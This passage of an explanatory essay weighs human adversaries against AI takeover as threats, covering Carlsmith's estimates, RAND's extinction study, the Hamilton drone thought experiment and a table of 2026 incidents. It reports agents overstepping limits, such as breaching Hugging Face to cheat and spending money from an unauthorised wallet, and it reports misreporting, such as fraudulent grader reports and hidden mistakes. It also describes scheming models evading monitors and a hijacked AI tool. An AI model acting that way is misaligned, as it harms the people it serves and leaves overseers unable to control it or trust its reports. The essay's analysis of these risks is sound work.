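Nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train armed machines to refuse illegal orders, and such a machine might refuse more dependably than a frightened conscript. But current training is a poor basis for this, because leading models that refused most harmful requests in text complied with most of them when they controlled a robot.

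The best reason to doubt the danger for now is that armed machines still need a lot of people. Ukraine's ground robots have operators, mechanics and drivers, any of whom could refuse to take part. The robots can hold a trench but can't arrest a minister or run a tax office. Plotters would probably have to wait until an army had replaced most of its soldiers with machines, which other people would notice. But those people would not notice if the machines had secretly been made to obey the plotters, so inspectors would have to check for that before the replacement.

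### Could AI itself become the main threat?

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, set out the case step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---:|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% |
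| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks worth using | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The estimates multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Companies already sell capable agents, and if the first two steps are therefore treated as certain, the other four estimates, unchanged, multiply to about 10%. The estimates are personal judgments, but the table makes it easier to see where people disagree. LeCun would probably put the fourth number far lower, while Narayanan and Kapoor would object most to the fifth.

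Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could do this without having a body or being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could make money, break into computers and recruit human allies. They would rely on people for physical tasks until they controlled enough machines of their own.

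Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose what goals an AI ends up with, because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They say people facing a superintelligent AI would be like a player facing a top chess program, unable to predict its moves but able to predict that it would win.

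In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, one expert in this camp said AI was more likely than not to disempower or wipe out humanity. The expert thought this could happen through a sudden "rogue AI" event, or gradually, as people lose influence while AI takes over more of what they do.

The chess comparison is limited because chess players start with the same pieces. Even the best chess program will lose to a master if it gives up enough pieces at the start. An AI in a data centre starts with no factories, soldiers or land, and has to get them from people who have them. Better planning should help, but nobody knows how large a material disadvantage it can overcome. War also involves fog, broken radios and false reports, which don't exist in chess and can ruin a very good plan.

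### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they hypothesized nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

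They examined these scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Engineered disease.** A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

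A disease that killed 99.99% of today's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The disease would have to kill more than 99.99995% of people to leave fewer than 4,000.

Vermeer's article sounds more reassuring than parts of the study. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the researchers could not rule out extinction by disease. They called the heating scenario "a true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would contribute.

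In every scenario, the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. The researchers concluded that the AI would fail if it lacked any of these, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

Killing everyone is much harder than forcing a surrender, however. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million, surrendered within a day. An AI trying to rule people would not need to find the last isolated village or run without human maintenance, since its subjects could maintain it. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against a quick extermination but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could take control.

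### Would human cunning be enough?

People usually outwit a machine by watching it, surviving the first encounter and trying again. An AI that planned to take over would have a reason to prevent this by behaving well until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get only one takeover attempt to learn from.

People would greatly outnumber even Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies, and unlike the copies, they have hands. But a small group can rule a much larger one. In 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people governed nearly 300 million in India, largely because Indians made up most of the police and army. A ruling AI would also need collaborators, at least at first, and collaborators can spy, steal and sabotage. If the copies are identical, a trick that fools one may fool them all, as KataGo's opponents found.

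Secrecy helps both developers and the models they test. Developers can record what a model writes and place copies of it in thousands of invented situations, so a scheming model could never be sure that an apparent chance to escape was real. But a model may learn to recognise these tests, and the records are becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

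An AI can think and write much faster than a committee can deliberate. That speed would matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a ten-minute nuclear crisis, but less in a struggle that lasted years. Factories, ships and harvests take time whoever is planning them, and people could use that time to learn.

People's strongest advantage at present is probably that AI needs them for upkeep. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips. RAND's researchers thought that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. An AI with any foresight would therefore keep engineers alive until robots could replace them. The engineers could strike or cut the power, but first they would have to realise what was happening and agree to act, and staff at a hospital that depended on the same AI might beg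 them not to. This advantage will also shrink as robots improve.

AI's own skill at deception makes that agreement harder to reach. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. When it had basic personal details about its opponent, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Winning a short debate is much easier than recruiting a saboteur, but current models are also much more capable than GPT-4.

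Human cunning would very likely defeat a present-day AI that had to fight people openly. It offers much weaker protection against a future AI that people trusted, depended on and had already connected to weapons and robots. The people who decide what to connect to such an AI would have to use their cunning earlier, before they give it that access.

### When nobody intends the harm

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down an American jet and killed its pilot. The software's rule for recognising missiles was too broad, and people had too little time to question it. There was no enemy attack, and the software had no aim of its own.

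In the recent Minab strike, forces in a hurry relied on outdated records and attacked a school. Some researchers expect the worst AI disasters to happen in the same way, on a larger scale. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest danger among catastrophes caused by human decisions. One route to war is automation that miscalculates and escalates a conflict without anyone wanting it.

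That ranking doesn't show whether people or AI are more dangerous, because Martin deliberately left out cases in which AI turns against its operators. Martin also describes the scores as initial intuition. A 2019 survey of researchers, which Martin draws on, covered threats from both people and AI. By the median answers, war, misuse and "other" scenarios accounted for about 40% of the probability, leaving roughly 60% for scenarios in which AI escapes human control. But the respondents' median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7.

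Haste may also explain some cases in which agents seemed to act on their own initiative. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies blamed much of their 2026 incidents on minor operational mistakes that gave models internet access. The companies had also set tasks so difficult that they drove the models to "cheat". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many AI and cybersecurity experts question the practices of both firms, which upgraded their chatbots aggressively while promising safety.

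An accident, such as one caused by a faulty detector, can only go so far because nobody is trying to find another route after a failure or hunt for survivors, as an enemy would. RAND's finding that extinction would require intent supports this argument. Yet an accident could start a war between enemies who do intend harm, and a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to extinction.

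Calling harm an accident can also excuse the people who decided to shorten the checks or launch the product early. They may have meant no harm, but they still chose to put others at risk.

### The drone that killed its operator in a thought experiment

One famous story should not count as evidence for any of these views. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes stopped it from attacking. When its developers trained it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

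Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. *Marin's Statement on AI Risks* recounts that the Air Force denied it had taken place, and that Hamilton soon confirmed he had been describing a thought experiment.

The reasoning behind the story is sound, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. Obeying earns 60 points, while killing the operator and attacking every site earns 100. If the developers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that option earns only 50 and the drone obeys. But destroying the tower and then attacking every site still earns 100, because nobody thought to penalise destroying the tower. A program trained to maximise its score could find this solution without hatred or a wish to be free.

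A thought experiment can show that a badly designed score would reward such behaviour, but not how often developers make this mistake or whether testing would catch it before anyone armed the drone.

### Who had the initiative so far

The documented cases look different depending on who set the aim and what the AI added.

| Case | Who set the aim | What AI did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026 | Russian forces | Probably steered the drone and was meant to choose the target | Three deaths |
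| Minab strike, February 2026 | American forces | Reportedly recommended the site from old records | 157 deaths |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Hackers | Helped the thieves after they hijacked it | $6.3 billion stolen |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI staff, who set a security test | Broke into another company's systems to cheat | A security breach, but no stolen customer data |
| Cryptocurrency payment, June 2026 | OpenAI testers, who set a task | Spent money from a wallet it had no permission to use | An unauthorised payment |

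The clearest recent example of people using AI against its owner is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation, as summarised by Futurism, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. The theft involved no physical force, but UN experts have long reported that North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency on its weapons programmes.

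Most of the evidence of AI showing initiative comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a page for cases in which its models had done things that nobody authorised or wanted. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most were from May or June, and OpenAI usually took months to notice or publish them.

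In a case that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was "ethical", but it went ahead. A second AI graded the work and marked some of the resulting answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks rewards of this kind may explain the Hugging Face breach, because a model that earns points for undetected cheating will cheat more often. In the payment case, the model reasoned that anyone could steal from the wallet it had found, and decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

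In these cases people set the task and the AI chose forbidden means. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls that breach a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. An AI that does this shows more initiative than a tool should, but much less than one that adopts a plan to rule people. Other cases are harder to classify. On 6 October, an AI that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", which sounds like rebellion, although the phrase alone can't establish a motive. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes models in the same batch that hid mistakes and made up data.

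All the deaths in the table came from attacks that people ordered. This supports the view that human adversaries have been the main threat so far, but it also partly reflects what each AI had access to. OpenAI's agents could reach websites and money, while the Russian drone carried explosives. If an agent that behaved like OpenAI's had controlled a weapon, it might have caused deaths that nobody ordered.

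There are surely other cases. Publishing them is voluntary under the framework announced in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and Tyler Johnston of the watchdog the Midas Project told Fortune that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events. A company that publishes its failures can also look worse than one that hides them.

Counts from the public have the opposite problem, because people share strange conversations far more readily than dull ones. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched over 180,000 transcripts of AI conversations that people had posted on X from October 2025 to March 2026, and found 698 scheming-related incidents. The number of reports rose 4.9-fold in those six months. The rise may be real, but more people were also using agents by March, so it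 doesn't show how much more often each agent misbehaved.

### Why a quiet record proves little about rare disasters

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 81 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war were 3.6% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of going 81 years without one. The same risk would make a nuclear war about 95% likely over the next 81 years. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it isn't enough to tell a tolerable risk from a disastrous one.

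The record for AI takeover is much shorter, and the systems keep changing. One model's failure to break out of a well-defended network doesn't show whether a later model could. GPT-6 Astra was far better at controlling robots than GPT-5.5, so anyone who judged language models by the older one would have been wrong within months. Experience with current agents helps predict what similar agents will do over the next few months, but it becomes less useful as agents gain new skills, more access or better reasons to hide.

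Past frequency is also a misleading guide because rare disasters can account for most of the total harm. Suppose people misusing AI kill 1,000 people every year, while an AI takeover would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The takeover would cause more deaths on average if its annual chance were above about 1 in 8 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so nobody can prove that the real chance is above or below that threshold. Human adversaries can also cause rare disasters, including nuclear war and engineered disease, so this arithmetic doesn't by itself make AI the greater threat.

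Some precautions make sense whoever is right. A firing circuit with a physical, key-operated switch that software can't close protects people from a hacker, a misbehaving agent and a faulty detector. It doesn't protect them from a general who holds the key and wants to seize power. To protect against that, the weapon would need at least two keys, held by people who don't answer to the same commander.
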